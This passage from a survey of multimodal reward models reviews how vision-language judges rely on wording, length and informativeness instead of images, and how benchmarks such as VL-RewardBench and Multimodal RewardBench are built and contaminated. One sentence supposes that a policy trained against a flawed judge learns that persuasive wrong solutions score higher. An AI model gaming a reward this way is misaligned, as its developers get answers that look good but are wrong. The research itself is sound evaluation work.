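|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (images) | 92.4% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| MMPR (images) | 95.5% | 84.0% | 97.7% |
| R1-Reward's mixture (images) | 78.4% | 84.1% | 38.2% |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 60.4% | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 57.6% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs (text) | 62.6% | 85.8% | 60.2% |

Training on any of the text datasets gives a hallucination score at least 15 points lower than training on any of the image datasets. This gap may overstate the value of images, because RLAIF-V consists of pairs that differ in false claims, and these may resemble the benchmark's pairs. The text datasets Tulu-3 and UltraFeedback probably contain few pairs in which one wrong colour decides the label.

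More surprisingly, the middle column shows that scorers trained only on text preferences judged short answers about images as well as scorers whose preference training included images. The base model can already answer many of these questions, so text preferences may be enough to train it to score answers higher when they match its own. Some questions may also be answerable from their wording alone. A long description with one false detail is harder to judge, because the scorer has to find that detail before it can check it.

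Safety preferences learned from text clearly can transfer to images. Tulu-3's text pairs produced a better judge of unsafe answers about images than two of the three image datasets did. A refusal to help with something dangerous reads much the same whether or not the request included a photograph. Transfer from images to text seems to work less well. Adding image preferences to the text datasets didn't improve results on text benchmarks, and text-only language models made better judges of text than Qwen2.5-VL did. Zhang, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a separate reward model for text.

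*MSRL* (March 2026) scales up the three-stage approach for judges that reason in writing. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained InternVL3.5 as follows:

1. The judge imitates 40,000 written analyses of text preferences, then practises on 400,000 more text pairs by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. The image encoder and projector stay frozen.
2. It continues on 20,000 multimodal pairs with GPT-5 captions in place of the images and videos. This judge then writes several analyses of each pair, and a program keeps a confident one that agrees with the majority verdict. The model learns to produce that analysis, along with the caption, from the image itself.
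3. It trains by reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs with the original images and videos.

The baseline is a judge with the same base model and the same multimodal preferences, but no text stage.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 56.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 4B, all stages | 62.4% | 80.5% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| 8B baseline | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
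| 8B, without stage 1 | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 8B, without stage 3 | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| 8B, all stages | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

The 8B model improved most on general questions, where its score rose by 18.2 points, compared with 3.7 on hallucination questions. Removing the text stage lowers the score by 12.7 points on general questions and by 4 to 5 in each of the other categories. On Multimodal RewardBench, the safety score rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, while the score on short questions about images rose only from 87.3% to 88.6%. *BaseReward* shows the same pattern, with large gains in the general standards for a good answer and small gains in perception.

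The 4B model fits this pattern less well, since its largest gain, 15.1 points, was on hallucination. The second stage may explain this. It trains the model to write GPT-5's captions from the images, which is visual training even though it uses no extra preference labels, and a smaller model may have had more to learn from it. The ablations can't test this explanation because they cover only the 8B model. Because the second stage uses images, the 72.6% without stage 3 isn't a result for text-only training.

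A judge that has learned from text pairs to check an answer claim by claim may catch more visual errors, even if it perceives images no better. But text pairs can't improve a frozen image encoder. In the toy case with the wording cue, they could help the judge use a correct reading of the image, but they wouldn't raise its 80% accuracy in reading the image. They could also make the judge worse by teaching it to rely even more on a wording cue.

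## Tests that remove or change the image

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reward model uses the image, so researchers remove, replace or edit the image and check whether the model's judgments change.

### Training reward models without images

Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images from training as well as testing. They trained InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, as a scorer on each of three datasets: VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled; POVID, in which GPT-4V planted errors in existing answers; and RLHF-V, in which people corrected a model's errors. They tested every scorer on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

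| Trained on | VLFeedback pairs | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The scorers averaged 91.4% on pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The POVID scorer made no mistakes on POVID but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V.

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scorers' accuracy on their own datasets by only 1.2 points on average. Removing them only at test time, from scorers trained with images, lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Those scorers may have learned to make some use of the images, but they could get nearly all of their accuracy from the text.

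The poor transfer may have causes other than reliance on wording. VLFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness and ethics as well as faithfulness, so a scorer trained only on false details could disagree with some of its labels. This doesn't explain the worst result, because POVID and RLHF-V both contrast an answer with a version that contains more false details. Length may partly explain that result. The chosen answer is usually the shorter one in POVID but the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, so a preference for short answers helps on POVID and hurts on RLHF-V. The amount of data seems to matter little, since a scorer trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on 79,000.

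### When the shortcut fails

To measure how far a scorer depends on wording, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only scorer on the same data. They used it to divide the test pairs from another dataset into those it ordered correctly and those it got wrong, and compared the standard scorer's accuracy on the two groups:

shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy where the text-only scorer is right − accuracy where it is wrong

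The result would be 100 points if the standard scorer always agreed with the text-only one, and about 0 if their mistakes were unrelated. Across the six transfers between datasets, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

Shortcuts don't explain all of this. An answer that ignores the question is worse whatever the image shows, so both scorers should mark it down. And if a pair is mislabelled, both scorers are counted as wrong when they choose the better answer.

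The remedy uses the text-only scorer to find the pairs that need the image. Both scorers train at the same time, and each pair's loss for the standard scorer gets a weight:

weight = text-only loss ÷ (text-only loss + standard loss)

weighted loss = weight × standard loss

Both losses are the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and training treats the weight as a fixed number. If the standard scorer still gives both answers the same score, its loss is 0.69. With the earlier toy cue, which is right in 85% of pairs, the text-only loss is 0.16 and the weight is 0.19 when the cue points to the chosen answer. When the cue fails, the text-only loss is 1.90 and the weight is 0.73, so these pairs count almost four times as much. Mislabelled pairs can also gain weight this way. The formula limits this effect somewhat, because once the standard scorer also scores the rejected answer higher, its loss rises and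 the weight drops back towards a half.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, and lowered accuracy on a scorer's own dataset from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six transfers, which suggests a good part of it was avoidable. The text-only scorer isn't needed after training, so reweighting adds no computation when the reward model is in use. Showing the scorers finer image detail also helped some of them, but dividing each image into up to 12 parts instead of 6 barely changed the degradation.

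The effect also shows up when the scorers choose answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, and GPT-4o graded the answers each scorer picked. Without selection, the model scored 43.4. The standard RLHF-V scorer lowered this to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. For the scorer trained on VLFeedback, which transferred best before reweighting, reweighting only raised the result from 49.0 to 50.2.

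### Preference training that ignores the image

DPO can learn from wording in the same way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, who devised mDPO, used ordinary DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference examples, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucination. But training with the images had only raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement to lose by removing them.

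The extra pairs in mDPO, which keep the answer and change the image, have their own loss:

loss = −log σ( r(original image, question, chosen answer) − r(altered image, question, chosen answer) )

Here r is DPO's implicit reward. Another term pushes the chosen answer's reward above zero, because without it DPO can make the chosen answer less likely as long as it reduces the rejected answer's probability by a larger factor.

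With both additions, Bunny's score rose to 2.96, and 42% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 56% after ordinary DPO. Without the image comparison, the score was only 2.36. The largest gain was on questions that assume something false about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17.

The best altered image was a random crop covering less than 20% of the original. With it, 27.0% of descriptions in a separate test contained a hallucinated object. With an unrelated image, the figure was 40.7%, about the same as with no image comparison (40.3%). The likely reason, based on the density-ratio analysis, is that an unrelated photograph only teaches the model whether the answer is on the right topic.

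Some of the reduction in hallucination comes from describing less of the image. On the AMBER benchmark, Bunny's descriptions included 67.4% of the objects that people had annotated in the images, down from 74.1% with ordinary DPO.

### Removing the image from a trained judge

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues tested general vision-language models as judges, without extra preference training. Their image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The table gives results for four judges on the benchmarks MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, after the researchers corrected labels they considered wrong.

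| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |

The image never added more than about 4 points, and LLaVA-OneVision did marginally better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

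Zou and colleagues think the judges are choosing the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, context or detail. In one example, someone asks for the name of a park. One answer gives a name and claims it is on a bench, and the other says the image doesn't show the name. The judge prefers the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, answers that the name isn't visible.

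To measure this, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone, ignoring accuracy. They then calculated:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59.0 points. The bias was 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, 40.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal, a less accurate judge overall. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o still chose the more informative one 73.7% of the time. That is less than 12 points below its rate when people preferred the more informative answer, even though people's preferences should depend heavily on the image.

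The benchmark hides this problem because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of its pairs. A rule that always picked that answer would score slightly higher than GPT-4o did with the image. When Zou and colleagues balanced the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with pairs where they preferred the less informative one, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

GPT-4o's bias may look larger than it is because GPT-4o also decided which answers were informative. Human annotators agreed with those decisions in more than 90% of a sample, so GPT-4o's role in making them can't explain much of the pattern across judges. A judge can also prefer a less informative answer because it is clearer or more concise, and the image wouldn't help the judge assess either quality.

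More informative answers tend to be longer, so a preference for longer answers could produce the same result. To check, the researchers asked GPT-4o to lengthen the shorter answer without adding information, and kept pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length explains some of the bias but apparently not most of it. The padding may also have affected the results, because judges could have marked down the lengthened answers for being repetitive.

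Removing the image gave further evidence that the judges made at least some use of it. The image helped them more in pairs where the less informative answer was better, and removing it increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points.

### Writing a corrected answer first

When GPT-4o answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference, its accuracy as a judge fell from 66.5% to 65.1%, although this method helps text judges grade mathematics. It became better at rejecting invented details, but it also rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

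BIRCH, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, starts from the answers under comparison:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image, corrects false statements and removes claims that the image doesn't support.
2. It combines the corrected answers into one reference.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference.

If an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 but the aircraft type isn't clear from the photograph, the reference might just say "a commercial airliner". The reference keeps any correct details from the answer, so the judge has no reason to penalise them.

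BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. When the less informative answer was better, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. The method took about twice as long per pair in a test with LLaVA-OneVision and helped weaker models less. It also depends on the judge finding mistakes in the answers. In one failure, the judge copied an answer's incorrect figure of 5.2 million into the reference instead of correcting it to 5,200 million.

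### What a small loss of accuracy can mean

A loss of 3 points sounds negligible, but these judges weren't far above chance to begin with. *Same Reward, Different Skills* uses a measure that takes this into account when testing policies:

share retained = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

Two benchmarks there had almost the same plain ratio of accuracies, 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction for chance, the share retained was 0.27 on one and 0.66 on the other.

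The same correction changes the results for Zou and colleagues' judges. With chance at 50%, GPT-4o kept 94% of its above-chance accuracy without the image on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but 71% on VL-RewardBench. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B kept just under 60% on VL-RewardBench, so the image accounted for about two fifths of their above-chance accuracy there.

The selection of pairs also affects the result. Removing the image has little effect on a judge's accuracy when the text gives away the better answer, even if the judge examines the image carefully. The effect is also small when the relevant detail is too hard to see. VL-RewardBench keeps only pairs that several smaller models got wrong, so it probably contains many pairs with hard-to-see details.

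A test set that depends more on images gives a very different result. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2 with the correct images, images from other examples or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell almost to chance with either replacement. But in many of these pairs the model must choose the better of two edited images, so blanking the images removes the answers themselves. The result mainly shows how much the loss of accuracy depends on the test, and is weaker evidence of how carefully Qwen3-VL checks written claims.

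To compare judges fairly, the questions have to stay the same. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on questions that they had written and filtered so that answering them required the image. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again with a black image or an unrelated one. The measure is the average of

drop in score ÷ (original score − 1)

where a rise counts as no drop. A judge that lowers a 9 to a 1 gets 1.0, and one that leaves it at 9 gets 0.

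| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The judges all scored the same questions, so easy questions can't explain this spread. A drop of 0.19 would take a score of 9 only to about 7.5, so GPT-5.1 kept giving high scores to answers it couldn't check. It lowered its scores only a little more when the image plainly showed something else, so the high scores can't be excused just because a black image could look like a failed upload.

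However, a judge that marks down unsupported answers is not necessarily good at judging. Gemini-3-Pro may lower the score when the image is missing but be less good at spotting a wrong colour when given the right image. Lee and colleagues also let three judges decline to give a score, which they did in 6.5% to 26.1% of cases, and the overall results changed little. Asking judges to inspect the question, image and answer separately before scoring improved results for Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 mini, but both still had clear weaknesses.

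### Changing one fact in the image

A black or unrelated image is easy to notice, so a more demanding test changes only the fact in dispute. Suppose a worked solution gives the value of a bar in a chart as 40, when it is 30. If a program edits the chart so that the bar reaches 40, a judge that reads the chart should change its verdict on the same text.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, ran this test on nine judges. Their score is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit minus the share that change when a program re-encodes the image without altering its content. A judge scores 0 if it ignores the image, but also if it reads the original chart correctly and doesn't notice the edit.

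To tell these cases apart, they also measured how often each judge, given the unedited image, scored the correct solution higher than the one with the visual error.

| Judge | Responds to the edit | Detects the error in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

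The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, where the judge detected every planted error but scored 0.00 on the edits. This result comes from only 22 examples, but the edit score alone would have made the judge appear blind.

Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions, the gap between the two columns arises because the judge reads the edited fact correctly less often than the original and because it sometimes changes its verdict after harmless re-encoding. For Gemini-3.5-Flash, the only judge in the study that they describe as current, the first contributes about 0.14 and the second about 0.03. It responds to most edits, so the near-blindness of the older judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge may not apply to newer ones.

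The detection test also has a weakness, because it assumes that the wording doesn't reveal which solution contains the planted error. If that assumption holds, a judge that ignores the image would be right at most half the time. POVID shows how easily it can fail. Rerunning the test without the image would show how much of the result comes from the text.

### An image that should make no difference

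In the tests so far, a judge did well if it changed its verdict when the image changed, but a judge can also react to an image without using what it shows. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, with 200 English sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket", which can be figurative or literal. Thirteen vision-language models were asked to choose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, based on the sentence alone. They saw each sentence without an image, with an image of its intended meaning, and with an image of the opposite meaning.

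In the main test, the prompt included an instruction to ignore the image. Adding an image of the intended meaning still changed 20.5% of the judges' labels, and adding one of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction changed 11.6%. Among the more recent judges, the two images changed 10.9% and 11.8% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's labels, and 20.0% and 18.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's.

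The changes didn't follow the content of the images. When a judge's label differed between the two images, the difference was in the direction of the meaning shown only 37% of the time. About as many labels became wrong as became right, so agreement with human annotators barely changed. It was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one.

An image reliance score can miss changes in a judge's verdicts. If removing the image changes a fifth of the verdicts but the gains and losses cancel out, the score is zero, the same as for a judge whose verdicts never change. Counting changed verdicts isn't enough either, because Omar and colleagues' judges changed many labels for no good reason. A useful test has to check whether verdicts change in the direction the image supports.

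Their experiment can't show that the mere presence of an image is responsible, because both images they tested were related to the phrase. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes. No person labelled the same sentence twice, so we don't know how often human labels would have changed.

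## Benchmarks: what reward models score and whether the score predicts usefulness

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of answers to questions about images, with labels for which answer is better. The score is usually the share of answer pairs in which the reward model prefers the one labeled better, so random guessing gets 50%. Researchers rank reward models by this score, and developers use it to decide which one to train against. But a developer needs a reward model that can find the best of their own policy's answers, and the answers in a benchmark mostly come from other models.

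### Where the pairs come from

Many ordinary preference pairs are so easy that they don't separate good judges from mediocre ones. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore filtered existing preference data for hard cases. Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs that every model got wrong in most of its three judgments. People then checked the remaining 3,785 pairs and removed about three quarters of them, for reasons such as a wrong label or answers that differed only in style.

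That left 932 pairs. The general ones came from VLFeedback and WildVision, and the hallucination ones from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. The researchers added 318 reasoning pairs by having commercial models answer questions from MMMU-Pro and MathVerse. Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the total, and most of the pairs tagged with an error type involve an error about whether an object is present. Later papers count 1,247 pairs instead of the original 1,250.

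The filter changes what a score means. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 62.5% on the benchmark, averaged over the three categories, but Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, got only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right because the researchers had selected pairs it got wrong. The 72-billion-parameter version wasn't part of the filter and got 32.8% right. Both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, but they are weak evidence of how well the models judge ordinary pairs.

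Multimodal RewardBench covers a broader range of tasks and focuses less on long descriptions. Yasunaga and colleagues assembled 5,211 items, including 1,200 short questions about images, 582 items on code and 1,008 on safety. The rest cover general correctness, general preference, college-level knowledge and mathematics. For each knowledge and mathematics problem, they had one model write ten solutions, then paired a correct one with an incorrect one so that style would reveal less about which was correct.

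The safety category includes 508 questions, such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, for which the chosen answer is always "unclear". A reward model can get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong depending on whether it scores short, non-committal answers above definite ones. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two reward models the same way on base models of different sizes. The smaller one scored 99.8% on these questions and the larger one 18.7%. This put the smaller model ahead overall, at 70.8% versus 65.9%, although it was behind on the average of general questions, knowledge, mathematics and code (60.2% versus 65.8%).

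MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, taken from the MM-RLHF human labelling project. Besides ordinary accuracy, it has a stricter score that counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model orders every pair of answers to that prompt correctly. The published strict scores are all multiples of 1/46, so they appear to be based on 46 prompts, which would make each prompt worth about two percentage points. The stricter score reveals weaknesses that ordinary accuracy misses. In tests by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 ordered 68.2% of the pairs correctly but got every pair right for only 41.3% of the prompts.

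Multimodal RewardBench 2, from December 2025, also covers answers that are themselves images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, writing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning. Li, Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o averages 59.7% as a judge on these tasks and Qwen3-VL-32B 64.6%.

MR2Bench comes closer to how developers use reward models. Yang, Ma and colleagues built it from the human rankings of images and the crowd votes on videos described earlier. In the main test, the reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of the judges tested, which include GPT-5, scores 50.7% on video questions.

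### Wrong reasoning with the right answer

A reward model can also misjudge the reasoning behind an answer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of 3,712 pairs, 738 of which test this. For these pairs, Chen, Yao and colleagues took fairly easy visual questions that several models answered correctly and had a model insert one error into the reasoning without changing the final answer. The error could be a misreading of the image, a logical fallacy or a slip such as a miscopied symbol.

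When one of two solutions contained a planted visual error, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the clean solution in 99.2% of pairs, GPT-5 with reasoning in 96.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 54.8%. The high scores may partly reflect skill with text, since a planted misreading can contradict the steps around it and a judge could notice that without the image.

Models did much worse on other pairs. In 960 of them, the chosen answer was just "Final Answer: X" and the rejected one was a full, well-structured solution that ended in the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 23.3% of these right, GPT-4.1 got 4.4% and Qwen3-VL-8B got 2.7%. Letting GPT-5 reason raised its score from 9.1% to 20.6%.

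Chen and colleagues attribute these results to length bias, but they used questions for which none of their models had produced a correct solution, so a judge may instead have made the same mistake as the model that wrote the long answer. Either way, a policy trained against such a judge would learn that a persuasive wrong solution scores higher than a correct answer that shows no working.

The benchmark also shows that a judge can be much more accurate when different models wrote the two answers. On pairs of short solutions, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 57.7% of the time when both came from the same model and 80.8% when they came from different models. The judge may have been recognising the better model's style, though the gap was only about three points for long solutions.

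### How scores have moved

In early 2025, the best judges on Multimodal RewardBench were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 72.0%. By April 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had reached 79.3% with DT2IT-MRM, the reward model trained on their cleaned-up data. It also scored 83.5% on VL-RewardBench:

| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average of categories | All pairs |
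|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 70.2% |
| BaseReward | 68.6% | 92.2% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 63.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 83.5% |

Most of the trained models' lead over GPT-4o is on hallucination pairs, which come from public datasets that developers also train on. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs also appear in the RLAIF-V training set. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got about 80% of these 326 right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on them, but had no lead on the other 921 pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed overlapping samples before training, so direct overlap shouldn't have inflated their 83.5% score. But training on other pairs from the same datasets can still teach a reward model what the planted errors look like.

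Whether DT2IT-MRM beats BaseReward is uncertain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that BaseReward's published category scores don't match its published total of 82.2%. Weighted by the number of pairs in each category, they average 86.1%. If the category scores are correct, BaseReward is ahead, but its developers haven't released the model, so nobody else can check.

R1-Reward's evaluation always put the chosen answer before the rejected one, so a judge biased toward the first answer would score well. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the released model, its category average on VL-RewardBench was 46.6%, not the published 71.4%. Some of the drop may come from verdicts their program couldn't read, because the model often got stuck repeating itself. Even so, the published figure is poor evidence that reasoning judges are as accurate as scorers trained on the same data.

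Scores for the same model also vary between papers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 49.5% on VL-RewardBench, while Yang, Ma and colleagues list it at 66.7%, and both figures are category averages. A 17-point gap of this kind is larger than most of the improvements that papers announce. Comparisons within a single paper are safer, such as this one by Yang, Ma and colleagues:

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | MR2Bench, images | MR2Bench, video |
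|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 71.8% | 87.1% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 70.0% | 72.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 69.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Molmo2-4B joint scorer | 82.2% | 73.2% | 92.4% | 62.5% | 50.7% |

GPT-5 comes last on Multimodal RewardBench but first on MR2Bench's image questions, with 87.1%. That score may be inflated, because GPT-5 also wrote one of the eight answers that people ranked, and a judge that favours its own style will do well whenever its own answer is the best. The small Molmo2 scorer beats all three commercial models on the two benchmarks closest to common training data but loses to them by 9 to 25 points on MR2Bench's image questions.

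The newest general model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5.2, so the comparisons provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026. Li, Fan and colleagues still used GPT-4o as their main reference point in October 2026.

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether gains on one benchmark carry over to another. They trained several models as judges on 142,000 public preference pairs, after removing questions that overlapped with the benchmarks. LLaVA-1.6 rose from 39.9% to 72.6% on VL-RewardBench, but only from 57.0% to 62.3% on Multimodal RewardBench with safety questions excluded. Its score on M-JudgeBench fell from 45.7% to 44.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 13 points on VL-RewardBench and nothing on Multimodal RewardBench. The training data included pairs from POVID and RLAIF-V, so the models probably learned to judge that kind of pair more than to judge in general.

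An average score can also hide a category in which a judge is dangerous to use. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on single steps taken by AI agents, such as clicks on a web page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the better step in 71.2% of planning cases but only 22.4% of safety cases, some of which involved malicious pop-ups.

### Do better scores mean better choices?

Li, Wei and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test whether a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench predicts its usefulness. Two vision-language models each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, and six judges chose among them. The correlation between the judges' VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement from their choices was 0.946 for one model and 0.914 for the other. When GPT-4o chose the answers, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

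These correlations are high, but they come from very few data points. With six judges, the 95% confidence interval around 0.914 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The benchmark also takes some of its reasoning questions from MMMU-Pro. General ability may explain much of the correlation, since a judge that can solve a multiple-choice problem will tend to do well both at judging solutions and at choosing among eight of them.

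Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on more open-ended tests. They compared DT2IT-MRM (83.5% over all pairs in VL-RewardBench), Skywork-VL Reward (73.1%) and IXC-2.5-Reward (65.8%). Each reward model chose the best of four answers from each of three policies on three tests. In eight of the nine combinations of policy and test, the improvements ranked in the same order as the benchmark scores. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM-Vet, where Skywork-VL Reward lowered the score by 2.9 points and IXC-2.5-Reward lowered it by 1.0.

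The reward models ranked differently when they labelled pairs for DPO instead of choosing answers. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions, LLaVA-OneVision scored 79.4 when Skywork-VL Reward chose its answers and 75.6 when IXC-2.5-Reward did. After DPO, it scored 80.6 with Skywork's labels and 82.5 with IXC's. DT2IT-MRM came first both times. A large lead on the reward model benchmark seems to carry over to both uses, while a smaller lead can help with choosing answers but not with training.

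### Two reward models with the same score

Li, Fan and colleagues changed little at a time in their experiments, which allows a closer look. Their reward model, the linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL model described earlier, learns from edited captions without human preference labels, except that they used accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench to choose which of Qwen3-VL's internal layers the head should read. Reading a middle layer rather than the last added 5.8 points in one comparison. The largest version scored 72.4% over all pairs in VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o.

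Once the layer was fixed, training for twice as long, using four times as many pairs or changing the loss shifted the Multimodal RewardBench score by at most 1.4 points. All these heads may have learned much the same reward. To test this, the researchers sorted the edited captions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the edits that lowered the CLIP score most and another on those that barely changed it, with 15,000 pairs each.

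| Test | Edits that CLIP notices | Edits that CLIP misses |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 56.8% | 63.4% |

The two heads tie on Multimodal RewardBench and differ by 6.4 points on hallucination, which is consistent with the density-ratio argument that the rejected answers define the reward. The reasoning gap is in the opposite direction, but it is less certain because it is based on only 317 pairs. It also isn't clear how the two sets of edits differ. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs the edit comes after the 77th token, and all of the second head's training pairs came from this group, so that head may have learned from errors late in a caption rather than errors that are hard to see.

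### Choosing among a policy's own captions

Li, Fan and colleagues then had Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters write sixteen captions for each photograph. The next table gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object, as measured by CHAIR. "No selection" is the caption the model writes when it always takes the most probable next token. "Best possible" is the caption chosen from the sixteen using the correct labels.

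| Prompts and policy | No selection | Head trained on edited captions | Head trained on the policy's errors | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B | 34.6 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |
| First set, 8B | 37.4 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 9.0 |
| Second set, 2B | 36.2 | 39.6 | 29.4 | 5.6 |
| Second set, 8B | 40.2 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 9.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter head trained on edited captions gets about three quarters of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench right. But when it chose among sixteen captions, its choices were slightly worse than no selection and about as good as picking one at random.

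A further test suggests why. The researchers added altered copies of the captions to each group of sixteen, most with a single planted error. Every scorer ranked an original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the difference in score was small compared with the ordinary spread among the sixteen captions, so it was little help in identifying the most accurate original. Telling a caption from a damaged copy of it is much easier than ranking sixteen captions that differ in dozens of ways.

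The heads could help on questions with definite answers, but their benchmark rank still didn't predict how much. On 500 hard questions about photographs, the 8-billion-parameter policy was often confidently wrong, and taking its most common answer gave 66.8% accuracy. The smaller head raised this to 77.6% and the larger head to 74.0%, even though the larger head scores higher on VL-RewardBench.

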